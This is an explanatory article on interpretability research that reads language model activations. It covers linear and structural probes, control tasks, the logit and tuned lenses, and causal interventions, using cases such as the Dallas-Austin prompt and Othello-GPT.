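# Interpreting intermediate representations in language model activations

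## Activations and what it means to read them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each entry in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. In between, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and much of what it works out on the way to an answer exists only there. Trying to turn activations into something a person can read is a branch of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute. Such attempts predate current models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites work from 1991 in which Elman tracked the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

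### One forward pass

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token in a table that it learned in training. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines Chameleon-7B, a mid-sized model in which each vector has 4,096 numbers.

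The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two components. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector at a later word can take up something from the vector at an earlier one. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately; Barez and colleagues credit it with much of the transforming of information and the recall of facts. Neither component overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, and the running total at each position is what researchers call the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and one leaves out a rescaling step, a layer does this:

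$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The model keeps only the sum, with no record of which component contributed what.

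After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score $z_i$ for every token $i$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, scores of 5, 3 and 0 become probabilities of roughly 88%, 12% and 1%. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each computation from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass.

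An activation, or hidden state, is the vector at one layer and one token position. A prompt of ten tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers at Chameleon's width. The model predicts the next word by applying the unembedding to only one of the 320. Each activation depends only on the tokens up to and including its own position.

### Why the numbers are opaque

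There is no reason to expect a single number in the residual stream to stand for a concept, such as the 1,200th for Texas or the 1,201st for the past tense. The model's components read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so, as Barez and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole coordinate system and adjust the matrices to match without changing the computation.

Inside the MLPs, the individual axes (the neurons) do matter, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. But a typical neuron responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a popular explanation, a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues call this only a hypothesis. Neurons with mixed meanings can arise even when a model has enough neurons for each concept to have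 its own.

The unembedding converts the final vector into a score for each token, but the model has no equivalent for reading intermediate vectors. Training adjusts the model based on its output probabilities, so the middle layers can represent information in any format that later layers can use.

Activations can be read because many concepts seem to lie roughly along directions in this space. If $\phi$ is the direction for a concept, the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$. The survey lists considerable evidence for this idea, but also enough counterexamples that it treats the idea as an approximation that is useful in some settings.

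### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "Texas", though a person would need to think of Texas to work out the answer. Here the intermediate representation is whatever in the activations stands for Texas.

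A model trained on enough text that mentions Dallas and Austin together could have memorised the completion without an intermediate step. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built a stand-in for the model in which 30 million learned features replaced the MLP neurons. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them, then traced how the features influenced one another. The trace contained a route from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas together with "capital" to Austin. It also contained a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin.

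A trace through a stand-in model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it output words that were not capitals. The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, turned the Texas features down and turned the California features up, the model answered "Sacramento".

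Researchers use two basic interventions of this sort, steering and patching. Steering adds a vector to an activation to push the model's behaviour in some direction. Patching replaces an activation, or part of it, with one from another run to see what changes. The California swap combines elements of both.

The Dallas example is a hand-picked success. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic acknowledges in its plain-language account of the research that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test, with fifty two-step questions. The researchers located a direction for each question's unstated middle term and replaced it with the direction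 for another term in the same category. On a prompt about the number of legs of the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across the set, the answer that fitted the new term ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Earlier results were more mixed. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) tested whether strengthening a model's internal recall of the middle term made its answer more consistent with what it knew about that term. It did in 60% of cases, not far above the 50% expected from an intervention with no systematic effect. But results varied widely by type of fact combination, and for up to 23% of the types, the two-step route appeared in more than 80% of cases.

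The intermediate entity does not always become readable before the answer, as Texas does before Austin. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest layer at which they could read off each entity in questions of two to four steps. The expected order held in two-step questions: on Llama 3 8B, the middle entity became readable at the subject of the question around layer 5, on average, and the answer at the last token around layer 10. In four-step questions, the final answer became readable at about layer 4, but the first intermediate entity only between layers 5 and 6. The researchers attribute this to early layers recalling many related facts at once and later attention layers picking out the one the question needs.

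### What a reading looks like

The tools differ in what they turn an activation into. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property they choose. It outputs a label, such as the name of a state, and researchers can combine its outputs across a sentence into a structure, such as the sentence's grammatical tree. A lens maps the activation to scores over the vocabulary, which gives a ranking of words with "Texas" perhaps near the top. A verbalizer is a second language model (sometimes a copy of the first) that takes the activation as input and describes it in sentences. It might write that the text is about a city in Texas and that the answer should be a capital. The model whose activations it reads is called the target model.

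Sparse autoencoders split an activation into a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and each feature then needs a label. Probes, lenses and verbalizers instead read the activation whole. The features in the Dallas experiment came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder.

### Decodable, used, privileged

Suppose one of these tools outputs "Texas" when applied to Haiku halfway through the Dallas prompt. People draw different conclusions from a result like that.

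The most modest claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that some tool can recover it from the activation. Even this claim needs care, because the tool may have inferred the information itself. A probe trained on enough examples could learn to detect Dallas and output Texas, so researchers compare probes against control tasks with random labels.

A stronger claim is that the model causally uses the information, meaning that changing it in the activation changes the model's behaviour as predicted. Texas could be decodable and still fail this test if it were present in the residual stream only because it is associated with Dallas, while the model got Austin from a memorised shortcut. The swap that changed the answer to Sacramento showed that the answer depended on Texas, which reading the activations alone could not have shown.

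Differences between what a probe can decode from activations and what the model uses are easy to find. The clearest example comes from small transformers that process sequences of balanced brackets, where researchers know exactly which quantities a correct solution could track. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could recover nesting depth and distance even on sequences unlike those in training, yet removing the corresponding parts of the activations had almost no effect on behaviour. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports that a probe could distinguish two kinds of task at every layer of Chameleon-7B, and attributes this to the different words in the tasks. Intervention, however, had its largest single-layer effect at layer 5.

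Information can also be readable when the model gets the answer wrong. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) decoded the correct final answer to two-step questions from the last token's activation in 71 to 86% of cases the models answered correctly and 33 to 65% of cases they answered incorrectly.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a subtler case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and a lens ranked "Spanish" near the top regardless of the task that followed. The researchers then swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French, and when asked to name a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence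 planted in the text. The model must register Spanish somehow to write it, but for that task it did not rely on the copy the lens was reading.

The direction a probe finds is also a poor guide to what drives behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements into sparse-autoencoder features and removed groups of them. Removing a group of features chosen partly for how they activate flipped the model's behaviour in only 17.6% of cases, and removing the features closest to the probe's direction flipped it little more than a third as often.

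Negative results also need caution. Barez and colleagues note that a model may have used a piece of information even if its behaviour survives the removal of that information, since the same information may exist elsewhere or another pathway may take over. A probe may also fail to find information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. Patching certain middle-layer activations flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes did well on activations that no longer affected the prediction.

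Verbalizers also raise the question of whether their output conveys privileged information, meaning information that could not have come from the input text and the verbalizer's own knowledge. Because a verbalizer is itself a language model, it could recover the word "Dallas" from the activation, add "Texas" from facts it learned in training, and write a sentence that is true of the text and even of what the target model used. That sentence would not convey privileged information, because anyone with the prompt and a map could have written it.

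Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that this concern is reasonable. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the verbalizer, to answer questions about the activations of another copy, such as which currency a country uses. The verbalizer scored 0.64 on average across six kinds of fact, and so did a copy given only the text. Because the scores were the same, these questions can't be used to determine whether the verbalizer used the activations or ignored them.

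A better test needs a target model whose knowledge differs from the verbalizer's. If the target model wrongly placed Dallas in Oklahoma, a verbalizer that wrote "Oklahoma" would have got information from the activation that the prompt does not contain, while one that wrote "Texas" would be drawing on its own knowledge. Li and colleagues use a stricter standard and count information as privileged only if prompting the target model could not elicit it. Even "Oklahoma" might not qualify, since one could ask the target model where Dallas is.

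## Trained probes and when a pattern counts as a representation

The simplest tool for reading an activation is a linear probe. Researchers run the target model on many texts, save the activations at one layer and label each with a property they care about, such as whether the word at that position is a noun or a verb. They then train the probe on the pairs, leaving the target model itself unchanged. For an activation $h$, the probe computes

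$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row for each possible label. Each row is a direction, and the label's score depends on how far the activation extends along it, with $b$ adding a constant to each score. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to make the correct labels likely, and the researchers then measure accuracy on texts not used in training.

High probe accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation is enough to predict the label. It doesn't show that the model uses the property, or even that the model computed it. For example, a probe may detect Dallas in the activation and output Texas, having learned the link between them in training. Low accuracy is harder to interpret because the activation may lack the property, the property may be at a different layer or token, or it may be encoded in a form that no weighted sum can detect.

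Research of this kind flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez and colleagues. Many of the classic experiments used models that are now mainly of historical interest, such as ELMo and BERT, but the problems found in those experiments apply just as much to probes on newer models.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to find out how much of the work a probe does itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as a past-tense verb. Grammar is no help in predicting such labels, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the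 probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

The results below come from ELMo, a recurrent network from 2018, and from an untrained network that served as a baseline.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One large hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
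| ELMo, layer 1 | One small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the probe with a large hidden layer are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the larger probe could also memorise almost all of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

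Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer seems to contain slightly less information about parts of speech than its first, and hardly more than an untrained network. Its higher selectivity suggests that its accuracy is instead lower because the word is harder to identify from that layer, so the probe has to rely more on what ELMo has computed about the word's role.

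Some researchers doubt that random labels are a fair control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor stand-in for a language task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the proposed probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random tags depend only on the word's identity, which activations do contain. Low selectivity is a reason to distrust a probe, but it does not show that the activations lack the property.

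A control is most useful when it targets the shortcut that a probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. The probes predict which activations will recover the correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all 50 real probes outscored their controls, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

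### The grammar of a sentence

A probe can also recover a structure that spans a whole sentence. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the words "the store was out of food" appear in a row, but the chef is the one who is out of food. A parse tree records this by linking "chef" directly to "was", while "store" is four links away.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the activations of ELMo and BERT. Most of what an activation contains has nothing to do with grammar, so they didn't expect the raw distances between activations to match the tree. They instead trained a matrix $B$ that keeps some directions and shrinks or discards others, and measured the distance between words $i$ and $j$ as

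$$d_B(i,j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts $B$ so that these squared distances match, as closely as possible, the number of links between words in sentences that people have parsed. To parse a new sentence, one computes the distance between every pair of words and finds the undirected tree that connects them all with the smallest total distance. A second matrix, trained so that the squared length of $Bh_i$ matches a word's depth in the tree, shows which word in each linked pair depends on the other.

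The same matrix has to work for every sentence, and it cannot combine information from neighbouring words, so any information from context must already be in the activations. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for baselines that lacked learned context.

Hewitt's plain-language account, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, also shows some of the probe's errors. In four sentences with a growing number of plural nouns between the subject and its verb, the probe on BERT correctly kept the subject and verb close together. But it also attached "the" to verbs, a mistake a competent parser would not make.

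### Beakers and their contents

A parse tree describes how a sentence fits together. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, asked whether activations also describe the situation a text is about, including changes the text leaves unstated. They used two older models, BART and T5, and texts about beakers of coloured liquid. Each text lists what every beaker contains, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix, so a reader has to work out the final contents.

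The researchers averaged the activations for the words that first described a beaker and trained a linear probe to predict from them what the beaker held at the end. This is possible because the encoders in BART and T5 process the whole text at once, so an early word's activation can reflect later events, unlike in models that read strictly from left to right.

On T5, the probe gave the correct final contents for 75.5% of beakers and got every beaker right in 14.3% of texts. Assuming that nothing had changed would give 62.7% and 0%, and a probe on a randomly initialised network scored 64.9% and 0.4%, so the T5 probe's advantage on single beakers is modest. In a second set of texts, from a simple adventure game with keys, doors and chests, the probe got 96.9% of entities right, compared with 81.8% for always guessing the most frequent state. On the harder test of getting a complete situation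 right, the probe scored 53.8% and the same baseline scored 1.8%.

In a more persuasive experiment, the researchers wrote two texts with the same starting contents, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. They then took the activations from the first text and replaced the ones describing the second beaker with their counterparts from the other text. The combined activations, which no actual text had produced, should represent a situation in which both beakers are empty. T5 wrote a next instruction compatible with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unmixed activations. For BART, the figures were 57.7% compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

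The researchers acknowledge that the situations are extremely simple. They also leave open whether the models make mistakes in writing because they stored the situation incorrectly, which matters for the philosophical question below.

### Othello and the wrong question

In a board game, the rules determine the situation exactly. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each move as one of 60 tokens and had no information about the board, the colours or the rules. After training, its top prediction on new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before training.

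The model could not have done this by memorising games. The researchers trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, only a little better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer cut the error rate to 1.7%. The same kind of probe stayed above 25% on an untrained network, so it was evidently not working out the board by itself. They concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

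*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same model with different labels. A linear probe classified discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the current player, whose colour changes every turn. It reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for the linear probe that classified discs as black or white.

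Some simple algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The colour of the disc is then the product

$$c = m \cdot t$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the model stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions, a linear probe can add them but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour. A probe with a hidden layer can approximate the product. Much of the 75% probably came from empty squares, which a linear probe can identify without knowing whose turn it is.

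The relative labels also suit the game, because the rule for trapping discs is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves and others that attended only to the opponent's.

The new labels also made the board easy to edit. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had changed a square by adjusting the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe classified it as the new colour. Nanda and colleagues instead added their own probe's "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with the older method.

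The linear probe for black and white failed because its labels described the board as a spectator would see it, while the model encoded the board linearly from the perspective of the player to move. Anyone who concludes from a failed probe that a model lacks some piece of information may also have used the wrong labels. There is no general recipe for finding the right ones, but it is a useful clue when a nonlinear probe succeeds, a linear one fails and a control rules out memorisation.

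Evidence for a learned board representation extends beyond one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching activations to the board, even without supervision, and found that the models learned similar board features. These results all come from models trained on Othello moves, however, and ordinary text has no comparable set of rules for checking a probe so exactly.

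### Deleting a property

The Othello edits are convincing because the game's rules determine which moves should follow from each change. For something like parts of speech, it is harder to say how an edit should change the model's next-word prediction. A cruder test is to delete the property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, which predicts words from the context on both sides.

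They trained a linear probe for the property and removed the directions it used. For a single direction $w$ of length one, the operation is

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

which leaves the activation with no component along $w$. Since other directions may carry the same information, they trained a new probe on what remained, removed its directions too, and continued until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

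Removing hundreds of directions can harm the model's performance regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards (%) | With random directions removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
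| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

BERT evidently relied on something in the part-of-speech directions, because removing them reduced its accuracy far more than removing random directions did. To check that this was part of speech and not a correlated property, the researchers gave the correct tags back to the model and retrained its final stage, which fully restored accuracy.

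By contrast, a probe for the start of a phrase was right 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet deleting that information did no harm. Across the six properties the researchers tested, a probe's accuracy was practically unrelated to the damage from removing the property, though six is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

The result for grammatical relations is less informative than it looks, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations destroys nearly everything, and random removal was almost as harmful. The result for phrases leaves open whether BERT uses them. The researchers intervened just before the final prediction, and they suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The method also removes only what linear probes can find, so a property stored like Othello's black and white could survive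 it.

### Information, use and error

Machine learning researchers often call any activation a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues for a stricter sense, taken from the philosophy of cognitive science, in which a representation helps explain what a system does. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation can be true only if something in BERT represents parts of speech and can get them wrong. Harding proposes three conditions: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use this information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

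Information is the easiest to test, because a successful probe establishes it. If $Z$ is the property, $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about it before one looks at the activation, and $L$ is the probe's average error (its cross-entropy loss), then the information $I$ that the activations carry satisfies

$$I(Z;h) \geq H(Z) - L$$

A better probe can only raise the lower bound on how much information the activations carry. Harding stresses that this information is a property of the pattern of activations over many inputs, since a single vector is informative only relative to some way of decoding it. Othello-GPT clearly meets the condition, since the probe was 99.6% accurate on games it hadn't seen.

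Harding's test for whether a model uses information about a property is to reduce that information in an activation while leaving everything else in it unchanged. If the model was using the information, its performance should suffer. This is difficult to do in practice. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the property, so the intervention has to prevent every plausible probe from decoding it. An activation also carries information about many properties, and removing one can easily disturb another.

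The Othello edits avoid much of this problem because they replace information instead of removing it. The model's predictions changed to fit the new board almost perfectly, which random damage would not achieve. However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards, the legal moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. In those cases, the model can't have worked out the full board before the moves. Editing the board late in the game still changed the moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use the board alongside some other method.

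For Harding, an activation misrepresents a property when it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having that property when it doesn't. An Othello activation can be edited to encode a disc as the current player's when it is the opponent's, and the model then predicts moves that are illegal on the actual board. This satisfies the condition, which requires only that error be possible in principle, but the researchers introduced the error themselves. An illegal move caused by one wrongly stored square in an ordinary game would be better evidence, though a model that makes one illegal move in 10,000 gives researchers few to examine.

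Some philosophers would drop the condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a system can reliably succeed at a task using a mostly inaccurate representation. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which limits how widely the notion applies.

To say that Othello-GPT's activations *mean* something about a board is a further claim than to say that the model represents the board. The most serious obstacle is explaining what makes an activation wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that information alone can't explain this, because a correlation has no built-in standard of correctness. If a state has meaning, it should be capable of being wrong without an outside interpreter to say so. But a language model is trained to predict tokens, and by that standard a model that predicts them well has made no mistake,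 regardless of what an observer thinks its activations are about.

The Othello case partly supports the view that activations have meaning. Training penalised illegal moves, and an activation with a misplaced disc tends to produce them, so the activation is in a sense wrong for the model's own task. But this doesn't establish that the activation is about a board, because the model only received sequences of 60 symbols. If the same sequences had recorded some other process with the same structure, training would have produced the same network, and the activations would have been equally "about" that process.

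Harding avoids this dispute by specifying the task in advance. The activations represent the board relative to the task of predicting legal Othello moves. One can accept this and use it to predict what the model will do after an edit without deciding whether the activations have a meaning of their own.

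## Reading a hidden state as a ranking of words

Unlike a probe, which can only detect properties that someone has labeled, a lens needs no labels, so a researcher can read the top of its word list without first guessing what will be there.

### The logit lens

The simplest version, the logit lens, dates from 2020 and requires no training. It applies the model's own unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer.

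Let $u_k$ stand for everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. In a model with $L$ layers, the final scores are then

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\!\left(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k\right)$$

where norm is a step that rescales the vector to a standard size. The logit lens sets the sum to zero, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Softmax turns these scores into probabilities in the usual way.

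Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, (2, 1), and that the vocabulary has three tokens, with the rows (2, 0) for "Austin", (0, 1.5) for "Texas" and (0.5, 0.5) for "the". Leaving out the rescaling, one multiplies the activation by each row:

$$\text{Austin: } 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 0 = 4 \qquad \text{Texas: } 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 1.5 = 1.5 \qquad \text{the: } 2\cdot 0.5 + 1\cdot 0.5 = 1.5$$

The probabilities are about 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07, so the lens gives "Austin". If the activation had a third number and all three rows had a zero in that place, that number would not affect the ranking, though later layers could still use it.

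The method could work because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which may keep the middle layers in roughly the same coordinates as the last one. In GPT-2, the readings approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer. According to Barez and colleagues, early layers tend to give a wide spread of tokens that later layers narrow down, with some exceptions.

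### When the coordinates change

A model need not use the same coordinates at every layer. For example, an early layer in the toy model might store the same content with its two numbers swapped, as (1, 2), and a later layer might swap them back. At the early layer, the logit lens would compute scores of 2, 3 and 1.5 and rank "Texas" first with a probability of 63%, although the model would go on to output "Austin".

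*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) reports that the logit lens fails on several models. On one passage run through GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top token in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read rather than a plausible next token.

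They also found a systematic bias, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$, this is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. In the toy example, the misreading that favours "Texas" is about 1.3 bits away from the correct distribution. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts, once for the logit lens and once for the model's real output. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages were 4 to 5 bits apart at most layers. By comparison, the averages for two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. Since averaging removes whatever is particular to one text, the logit lens must give some tokens too much probability regardless of context. A token that rises or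 falls from one layer to the next may therefore reflect a fading bias rather than a change in what the model will predict.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction, the tuned lens, which adds a trained matrix $A_\ell$ and a trained vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector accounts for the average contribution of the later layers, which the logit lens wrongly treats as zero. The matrix converts the layer's coordinates to those of the last layer. In the toy example, a matrix that swaps the two numbers would turn (1, 2) back into (2, 1) and restore "Austin" to the top of the ranking.

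Training leaves the model and its unembedding unchanged and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to minimise the average of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, q_\ell)$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own output and $q_\ell$ is the lens's distribution at layer $\ell$. If the model is going to give a wrong answer, the lens learns to predict the wrong answer. This removes one worry about probes, that they learn correct labels the model itself doesn't know. But it rewards a lens for guessing the outcome, even at the cost of skipping the intermediate steps.

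Lenses are usually judged by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a predictor as uncertain as it is. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and of GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between separately trained models. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and had far less bias than the logit lens. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

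The tuned lens works on more models, which made it possible to repeat an earlier experiment in which the prompt contains examples with wrong answers. On a task about how two sentences relate, the accuracy of BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models fell to chance at the last layer. The tuned lens got better answers from an earlier layer, so these models had lost an answer that was recoverable partway through.

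Good predictions don't show that a lens relies on the same information as the model. To test this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction. It searches for the direction in the activations whose removal changes the lens's output most, where removal means setting every activation's component along that direction to the average. For a direction $v$ of length one, the quantity to maximise is

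$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(h) \,\|\, q(h_{-v})\big)\right]$$

with $h_{-v}$ the activation after removal. The search then repeats at right angles to every direction it has already found. Finally, the researchers remove the same directions from the model's own activations and see how much its output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. A further test on Pythia 160M replaced an activation's content along the ten most important directions with content from another text, and checked whether the predictions of the lens and the model changed in the same way. Agreement was better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

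These are averages over many texts and the whole vocabulary. They make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies mainly on information the model doesn't use, but they don't show whether the model uses the top word in any particular reading.

### English words in the middle layers

The most debated reading from a lens concerns multilingual models. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7% English. They gave it four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), to translate. They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could read the probability of both the Chinese and the English word at every layer. In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

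"Do Llamas Work in English?" used the logit lens, despite its faults, because a tuned lens would have hidden the English the paper was looking for in the intermediate layers. A tuned lens trained to predict the final Chinese word would learn to turn any English in those layers into Chinese.

In the translation task, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply, and Chinese overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to 70. The gap-filling task showed the same pattern. When the model only had to repeat a word, Chinese rose alongside English, but English still tended to rise before German, French and Russian. Wendler and colleagues suspect that Chinese differed because all their Chinese words were single tokens, while only 13% of the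 Russian ones were.

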